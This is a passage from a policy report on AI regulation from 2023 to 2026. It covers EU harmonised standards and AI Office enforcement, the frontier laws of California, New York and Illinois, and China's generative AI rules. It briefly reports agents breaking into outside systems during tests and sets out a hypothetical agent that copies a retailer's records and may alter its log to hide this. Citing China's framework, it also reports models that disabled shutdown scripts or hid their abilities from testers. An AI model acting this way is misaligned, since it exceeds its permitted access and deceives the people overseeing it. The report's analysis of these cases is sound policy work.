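Harmonised standards supply the detail for high-risk systems. In May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and electrical standards, to write them. A joint committee drafts each standard, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It adds an annex that matches the requirements to articles of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the matches. National standards bodies then comment on the draft in an enquiry and normally hold a formal vote.

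The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which the European Ombudsman describes as automatic compliance with the corresponding law. A regulator can still challenge the developer, but the regulator has to find the fault. Following the standard is voluntary, and the presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard deals with.

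The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exception, the two bodies would skip the formal vote on an AI standard if its enquiry went well, and deal with the comments in the next edition. Developers would get a usable text sooner, but it might contain faults that commenters had already pointed out.

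Two of the standards bear directly on risk management, and developers often confuse them with ISO/IEC 42001.

| Standard | Subject | Status in December 2026 | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management by developers of high-risk systems | Published in July; cited on 14 October | Yes, for Article 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Management of risks from AI systems | Draft; the German public enquiry closed on 11 November | None yet for Article 9 |
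| EN ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI within an organisation | Adopted as a European standard in March | None |

Article 17 requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, documenting and correcting their products. The standard EN 18286 gives the chlorine firm an agreed way to organise this work and show that it has done so, but the firm still has to find out whether its agent is safe. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything", which oversells it. The presumption began when the Commission cited the standard in October, not when the standard was published, as Digital Policy Alert records.

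The risk management standard will matter more for Article 9. The draft requires a developer to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them and check that the controls work, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. The developer must also set objective criteria for an acceptable risk, but DIN, the German standards body, notes that the draft does not specify the acceptable levels. Neither the Act nor the standard will therefore give a chlorine firm a maximum failure rate, and the firm will have to derive one from drinking-water rules or its own analysis.

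### Why an ISO certificate is not enough

European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023) unchanged. This made it a European standard, but not a harmonised one. The AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the text was not fully aligned with the Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and the two bodies wrote a separate standard, EN 18286.

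The mismatch matters because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's processes, whereas Article 9 concerns the dangers of a particular product. DIN notes that the draft risk management standard is not meant for risks to organisations.

A certificate holder has a head start on meeting Article 17, but it would still need to compare its procedures with that article and run the tests that Article 9 requires for each high-risk system.

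### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 to systems sold on their own, and a year later to AI built into regulated products. LexisNexis' *EU Commission to publish AI Act guidance on interplay with GDPR* reported in October 2025 that the delay in the standards had led to calls for a pause. The next month, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have made the new dates depend on whether the standards and the assessment bodies were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead and passed the law in July 2026. It gives developers of separate systems 16 more months to comply and developers of AI inside products 12 more months.

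According to its opening recitals, the Omnibus was needed because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late, which made compliance a heavier burden than legislators had expected. The Commission had contributed to the problem by missing its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, its second missed deadline according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Without that guidance, a firm might have spent months preparing for rules that did not apply to its product.

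Cost was the other main complaint, especially from small firms. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft risk management standard alone, and the staff time needed to apply it would cost far more. The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form of quality management that the Act had reserved for the smallest, and it extends some other relief to somewhat larger companies. Under the Omnibus, developers and deployers also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, and need only take measures to support that knowledge.

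The law describes these changes as simplification "without reducing the level of protection". That may be true of the paperwork, but it is harder to accept for the delay, because an applicant rejected by a biased hiring program in early 2027 will not have the protection due under the original timetable. Developers could also have followed Article 9 without a standard, though at greater expense and with less certainty. The strongest argument for waiting is that hundreds of firms working alone might have produced files that no regulator could compare.

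Whether the extra time is enough depends on the draft risk management standard, which went to enquiry in May 2026. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the risk management standard would gain legal force in spring 2027, several months before the first high-risk rules apply. Even then, a small developer would have to redesign its procedures quickly, and the fixed dates leave little room for another delay.

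### Enforcement begins

The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and require its developer to reduce a risk. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

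The maximum fine for these developers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore owe up to €900 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million. Prohibited uses carry a higher maximum of €35 million or 7%. Neither fine has to match the harm, and a catastrophic accident could cost the public far more than the largest penalty.

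The power to evaluate models addresses the main weakness of voluntary testing in Britain and the United States. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how developers must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But the AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before release. Developers notify the office and send it their reports under the Code, then decide for themselves whether to release the model.

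The Commission says it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only when those are not enough. The public learns almost nothing from these private dialogues, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer changed its practices or only promised to.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in an interview on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, which is consistent with Mätzler's date. Some accounts give 29 August or 1 September, probably because Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend and the Commission issued a statement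 the following Tuesday. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported the post and the statement.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Many of the questions concerned copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview that the Commission also wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second, stricter request and then impose a fine.

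In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into outside organisations during tests, including OpenAI's breach of the software platform Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that come from development as well as from use. The exemption is easier to defend for an unreleased prototype than for a model that customers are already using. If the view that the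 Act does not cover these incidents prevails, the AI Office will have little authority over the stage at which some of the most capable agents first run.

### A small office with a growing job

The unit that would evaluate frontier models had 36 people a few days before enforcement began, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Larger published figures count different groups. Virkkunen told the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the whole AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employed 71, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

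If the Commission fills every post, the two units will have about 111 people. According to Lawfare, the research group Pour Demain considered the planned staff inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Headcount is a rough measure of capacity, since one engineer who can examine a model directly may be worth several who can only read its documents. But a single cyber test can occupy specialists for days, and the office also has to read reports, answer complaints and prepare cases that will hold up in court.

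Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now also supervises AI systems made by the same corporate group as the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Legislators asked the Commission to give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent experts, but according to Politis, the posts the Commission has advertised are contract positions.

The Commission is partly addressing the shortage by using outside expertise. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for firms that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who knows that a test report is misleading could save the office weeks of work if they trust the whistleblower channel.

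Some politicians want the office to act sooner. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the dispute is about how quickly the EU found out and what it did next.

Outside the AI Office's areas, enforcement of the high-risk rules will fall mainly to national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, the Chinese business news site Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A firm selling its chlorine agent across the EU might therefore have finished its risk file but had no confirmed office to contact with questions in most countries.

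## 2024 to 2026: American states require disclosure

American states began to write rules for frontier models while Congress passed none. California went first, and its legislators at first wanted much more than disclosure. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have needed a yearly outside audit, and the state's Attorney General could have sued it.

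Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. These objections don't fully explain the law he signed exactly a year later, which also selects models by computing power. The larger change was in what developers have to do. A badly set threshold in a disclosure law creates some unnecessary paperwork for the developer of a harmless model, whereas in SB 1047 it could have delayed a useful product.

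### From the veto to "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a better approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The state would trust developers to design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, and would give outsiders ways to check developers' claims about those safeguards. The group's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

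Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, around these priorities the next month. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A model with 300 billion weights trained on 60 trillion tokens would just qualify, by the usual rule of thumb. The total includes later fine-tuning, so an older model can become a frontier model through further training. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller developers must still report incidents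 and publish basic facts about each new model, but the Act's fines apply only to large developers.

The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

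This definition leaves out most of the harm that AI does. It excludes biased hiring tools and smaller crimes, even when the crimes add up to a large total. If criminals used a model in 600 separate attacks on hospitals, each costing $2 million, the damage would be $1.2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The 50-person threshold resembles the British regulator's limit for industrial accidents, but California did not attach a maximum probability to it as Britain did.

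A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

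The second document is a transparency report, which developers must publish by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card, the report that developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains the same information. Developers may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

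California's Office of Emergency Services also receives two kinds of confidential report. Large developers send it a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must tell it about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

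Developers can leave bad news out of a summary, so the law also protects employees who report it. A developer may not punish or silence staff who warn the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. However, these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees, such as a software engineer who happens to find a falsified test result, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

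### Recognised standards, without a required method

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards and accepted industry best practices. The developer might explain that it organises its work under the four functions of the NIST framework, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and tests models using a method shared by several developers. The law names none of these documents, and following them gives a developer no presumption of compliance like the one EN 18286 provides in Europe.

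Because SB 53 doesn't require a particular test, developers can adopt better ones without waiting for legislators. But the state also has no required test for judging whether a framework is too weak. A developer that sets a very high threshold for cyberattacks can comply fully with the law by publishing the threshold and keeping to it.

The legal duty to follow the framework is still an advance on the voluntary promises of 2023. If a developer writes that an outside team will test every new model for help with weapons, and then skips the test, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But because a vague promise carries hardly any legal risk, a developer's lawyers now have a reason to prefer "where appropriate" to "before every release". A developer can also remove a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

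### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators also began with a stronger bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) dates the amendment that put those changes into law to 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

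Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; main duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
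| Documents | Safety framework; report with each new model; regular summary of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of owners and contacts every two years | The same as California, plus a yearly statement of owners and contacts and an audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Audit | None | None | Every year, by an independent third party |
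| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

California and Illinois require the framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York's regulator therefore has a better basis for rejecting a framework that offers only generalities. However, New York's RAISE Act contains no protection for whistleblowers, while California and Illinois have much the same whistleblower provisions.

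The audit is Illinois' main addition. Advocates had failed to get one into the two earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety and can read the unredacted documents.

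A framework might state that an outside team will test every model for cyberattack skills before release. The auditor would ask for the contract, the team's report, and the dates when testing ended and the model was released. If the developer released the model three days before the team finished, the auditor would record a material deviation and explain why it happened, and could recommend a fix. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

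The auditor compares a developer's conduct with specific public promises about dangerous models, which goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. As in that audit, the auditor does not have to decide whether the model was safe to release or whether the threshold for cyberattack skills was too high. The first results will probably appear well into 2028, and a developer might release several generations of models by then.

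### An agent in someone else's database

The three laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, and a hypothetical case shows how narrow it is. A large developer is testing a new agent's hacking skills on a simulated network that somebody has left connected to the internet. The agent finds the connection, guesses a password and copies 40,000 customer records from a retailer's database. An engineer discovers this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, when the reporting duties in all three states are in force.

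None of the three laws requires the developer to report the break-in. An incident is critical only if it fits one of four descriptions. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but nobody touched the weights here. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which would require more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The third is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the agent hurt nobody. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent went through an open connection, which is not obviously deception.

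Other facts would change the answer.

| What else happened | Reportable in the three states? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| The agent altered its activity log to hide the break-in from the developer | Probably, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| The database controlled drug doses, and a patient was injured when the agent changed one | Yes, as a loss of control that caused injury |

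In the second case, the developer might argue that it is exempt because it designed the test to bring out such behaviour. That argument looks weak if the test was meant to measure hacking skill, because the agent deceived its developer when no one was testing for deception.

If the incident is reportable, the developer must tell an office within New York's Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. By the same time it must tell both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the state's Attorney General. It has until 16 March to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If other patients are still in imminent danger, the developer must inform a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. This 24-hour rule applies only to an incident that is already critical, so if the agent has changed a dose but no patient has yet received it, the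 developer could argue that it has nothing to report.

None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the retailer, although other laws on data breaches might. The states could still learn of the original break-in if the developer mentions it in its next summary of risks from internal use, or if a safety employee reports it as a sign of a larger danger. By contrast, signatories to Europe's Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt.

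### What the first year has shown

Cases like this had already happened by November 2026, when Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed California's law for the Carnegie Endowment in *Trust but Verify*. They note that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They conclude that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

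More than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, several basic choices were still open. According to Singer and colleagues, these included which companies the policies should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The law allows for some of this uncertainty by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one can miss dangerous ones.

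The public has seen little of the evidence the law is supposed to produce. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029. Until these appear, outsiders cannot tell whether a low number of reports means developers are careful or the definition of an incident excludes most of what goes wrong.

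Singer and colleagues know the subject unusually well, but some of them also have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the group behind the 2025 California report, has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the advisers works for OpenAI. They do criticise the incident reporting and say more should follow SB 53, which counts in their favour.

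John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion about the basic design in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Support from such a think tank suggests that disclosure has wider political appeal than SB 1047 had, but it does not show that the laws have prevented any harm.

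### Is disclosure worth having?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so California will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. This is largely right. State officials read what developers send them, but SB 53 doesn't give them the power to test models, as the EU's AI Office can. A developer could publish a thorough framework, carry out half of it and go unnoticed for years. Illinois' audit will help with that problem, but it cannot correct a framework whose thresholds are too lenient.

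Defenders reply that legislators need evidence before they can write better rules. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that timely disclosures give the state the data it needs while leaving developers room to experiment. Singer and colleagues describe the underlying dilemma, which is that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, a serious accident may come first. Published frameworks do help, because legislators can use them to compare seven developers' thresholds for biological weapons and see which developer has none.

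The defence is much weaker for incidents. Under all three laws, a developer can keep most near misses to itself. Regulators would have learned something about how test environments fail from a report on the agent that copied 40,000 records, with almost no burden on the developer. A broader duty to report, with a promise not to use honest reports to impose fines, would produce more of the evidence needed to write later rules.

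The fines are small beside the revenue of the companies they cover. For a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is about 18 minutes' income:

$1 million ÷ $30 billion × 525,600 minutes ≈ 18 minutes

The EU's maximum fine for a developer of that size is about 900 times as large. Fines for repeated violations of the state laws would add up, but they would do little to deter a company that expected to gain a few weeks on a rival by skipping a test. Bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent. All three laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that lost a case over one would have to explain itself to customers and investors who had believed the statement.

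Other critics say the states together regulate too much. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating, and wants a federal law to replace it. The R Street Institute, which also favours free markets, lists the RAISE Act among the ten worst state AI policies. A start-up would struggle to follow fifty different codes, but according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, the frontier laws apply to only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

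The three laws are also nearly the same. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the RAISE Act is aligned with California's rules, while state bills on matters such as discrimination and child safety vary. A developer can comply in all three states by writing one framework that satisfies New York's stricter wording and sending every incident report within 72 hours. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the common model as the basis for a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism". California and Illinois also stop their cities and counties from adding rules for frontier developers.

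The risk of a patchwork of state laws grows if more states pass their own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states still disagree on key definitions and scope. Illinois will accept an equivalent federal audit in place of its own, but it has no such provision for an audit under another state's law. If a second state required an audit, a developer might have to pay for two audits of the same conduct.

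### Washington tries to override the states

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop state AI rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on them in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* argued that the moratorium might have prevented "a patchwork of 50 AI codes". The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules.

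President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. IAPP reported that under the order, the Justice Department would sue states over their AI laws and the government would reduce some states' federal broadband funding. In it, Trump complains of 50 different regulatory regimes, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration still needs a court or Congress to override one. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within weeks of the order, and Illinois passed its law the following year.

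The order may still discourage other states, because a poor state might not risk losing its broadband money. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (August 2026) advised companies that some state laws might yet face challenges under the order or the White House's proposed national framework. All three frontier laws offer a way to avoid some conflicts with federal rules. A developer can follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's if state officials designate the federal rule as at least equally strict. KPMG considers it unclear whether this would protect the state laws from a challenge.

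Some members of Congress would rather adopt the states' approach than abolish it. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Institute for Law & AI compares the draft's transparency and incident reporting rules with those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft would add regular checks by independent companies and give CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year to administer the system.

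Members of Congress proposed stronger federal bills in the autumn, some of which would let officials block a release. Any of them would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the administration's preference for light regulation to limit what can pass. As of December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws. California's law was in force, and developers had less than a month to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws.

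## 2023 to 2026: China and the international bodies

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, more than two years before California's law on frontier models. China has no general AI law, so these rules apply to particular services. National technical standards set the tests, and voluntary guidance covers less familiar dangers such as loss of control.

### Filing a generative AI service

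The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services cover companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most chatbots could, the company must assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

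The company tests its model and sends the results, the test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial branch of the CAC. Officials there try the model themselves and forward the file to Beijing. The CAC then publishes the names of the services it has accepted, but not their test results. The procedure is called a filing but works much like a licence, because companies normally wait for it before they launch. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed it.

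The tests come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its requirements of February 2024, which it later developed into a national standard, set numerical thresholds, which NIST and ISO left out. The company must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It must also test the model on at least 300 questions drawn from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of legitimate questions, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

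A model that only just passes could still answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions. A criminal who tried ten such questions would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer, if the chances were independent. A larger limitation is that most of the 31 risks on TC260's list concern content, including subversion, discrimination and false information, so a good score is weak evidence about what an agent might do on someone else's network.

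China's national standards are either mandatory or recommended. Of four standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025, only the one on labelling AI-made content is mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards*. But a company would be unwise to ignore a recommended standard that officials use to judge its filing. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counted nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

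### The AI Safety Governance Framework

After its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to issue more binding law and instead exerted its influence through TC260's yearly framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 published the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society, including AI escaping human control.

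Loss of control has been in the framework from the start. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 version did not rule out that a future AI could obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for power. The 2025 version added that such a system might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In version 3.0 (2026), TC260 cites reports of models that had already disabled a shutdown script, hidden their abilities from testers, or broken out of a test and entered real outside systems.

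The new version also adds a risk category for agents and an appendix on managing them. It lists four places where an agent can go wrong: its identity and permissions, its planning, the tools it calls and its memory. At the imaginary waterworks, examples would be a stolen password, a misunderstood instruction, a tampered sensor reading and a false record of yesterday's dose.

In 2025, TC260 began grading risks by how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. An agent that adds chemicals to the water of 80,000 people would therefore need stronger safeguards than the same agent drafting billing letters. The framework also acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open models, which several leading Chinese developers publish, and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

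Companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed for *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, said regulators can measure a company against it. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2025 that the previous version, whose contributors included Alibaba and Huawei, might become a basis for later policy. This has partly happened. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say users should keep the final decision. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry digest from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, reported that in July the government approved the drafting of a mandatory safety standard for agents, and that binding rules on AI companions and other services that imitate people took effect.

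### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It was the closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety framework. Its thresholds are yellow lines, which give early warning, and red lines, which mark unacceptable risks.

| Zone | Position | What the developer does |
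|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Releases the model normally and keeps monitoring it |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthens the safeguards and limits the release |
| Red | Beyond the red line | Suspends development, release or both |

To judge how risky a model is, assessors look at the setting in which it will run, the source of the threat and the ability that would make the harm possible. For an attack on a hospital, these would be a poorly defended network, a criminal gang and a model that can break in. The developer can lower the risk without making the model less capable, for instance by denying anonymous users access. However, this judgement becomes unreliable once the weights are public, because the developer no longer controls the setting.

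The laboratory then tested a range of recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, deception and self-replication. It found that none crossed a red line. It placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion, and could not rule out the yellow zone for most of them in biology and chemistry. These results date from mid-2025 and do not show that the much more capable models of late 2026 are safe. The framework has no legal force, so a commercial developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot can ignore it.

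### What is known of enforcement

Under the Interim Measures, regulators can warn a company, order corrections or suspend its service. They can also impose the penalties in China's data and cybersecurity laws. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 offending AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign. The law firm 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest for June 2026, lists five AI-rumour cases that police in Shanxi province publicised, and a penalty for fake videos of police interviews.

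The June cases all concern what people made with AI, so they offer little evidence of whether a regulator would stop a model that could help someone make a weapon. For technical risks, an official research institute quoted in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a combination of self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, admits that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

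People harmed by AI can also sue. Under an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, a company that provides generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). In its commentary, the court adds that the more autonomous the AI is, the higher the company's duty of care. Fault may be hard for a victim to prove without access to the company's records, and keeping good records would make it easier for the company to defend itself.

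### Promises of a law, and a warning from *Qiushi*

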